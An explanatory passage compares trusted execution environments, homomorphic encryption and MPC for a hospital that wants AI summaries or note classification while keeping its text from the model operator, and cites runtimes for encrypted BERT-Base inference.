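Only the TEE is fast enough for summaries from a large model. It is a reasonable choice if the hospital mainly fears criminals or a single dishonest employee at the operator. If the hospital fears the operator as a company, homomorphic encryption and MPC would give the right kind of protection but take hours per summary, so it would do better to run a model with published weights on its own guarded hardware or find an operator it trusts.

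Homomorphic encryption is more practical for smaller tasks, such as sorting the hospital's notes by diagnosis, which a model like BERT-Base can do. You et al. ran this model under homomorphic encryption in 15 seconds on one H100 and in 4.9 seconds on eight. They used the method of an earlier system, THOR, which had taken about ten minutes on an A100, and their software cut that to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. A hospital that sorts its notes overnight could accept such delays and would not have to trust the operator with the text. It would still have to check a sample of the results, because the encryption does not show which model produced them.
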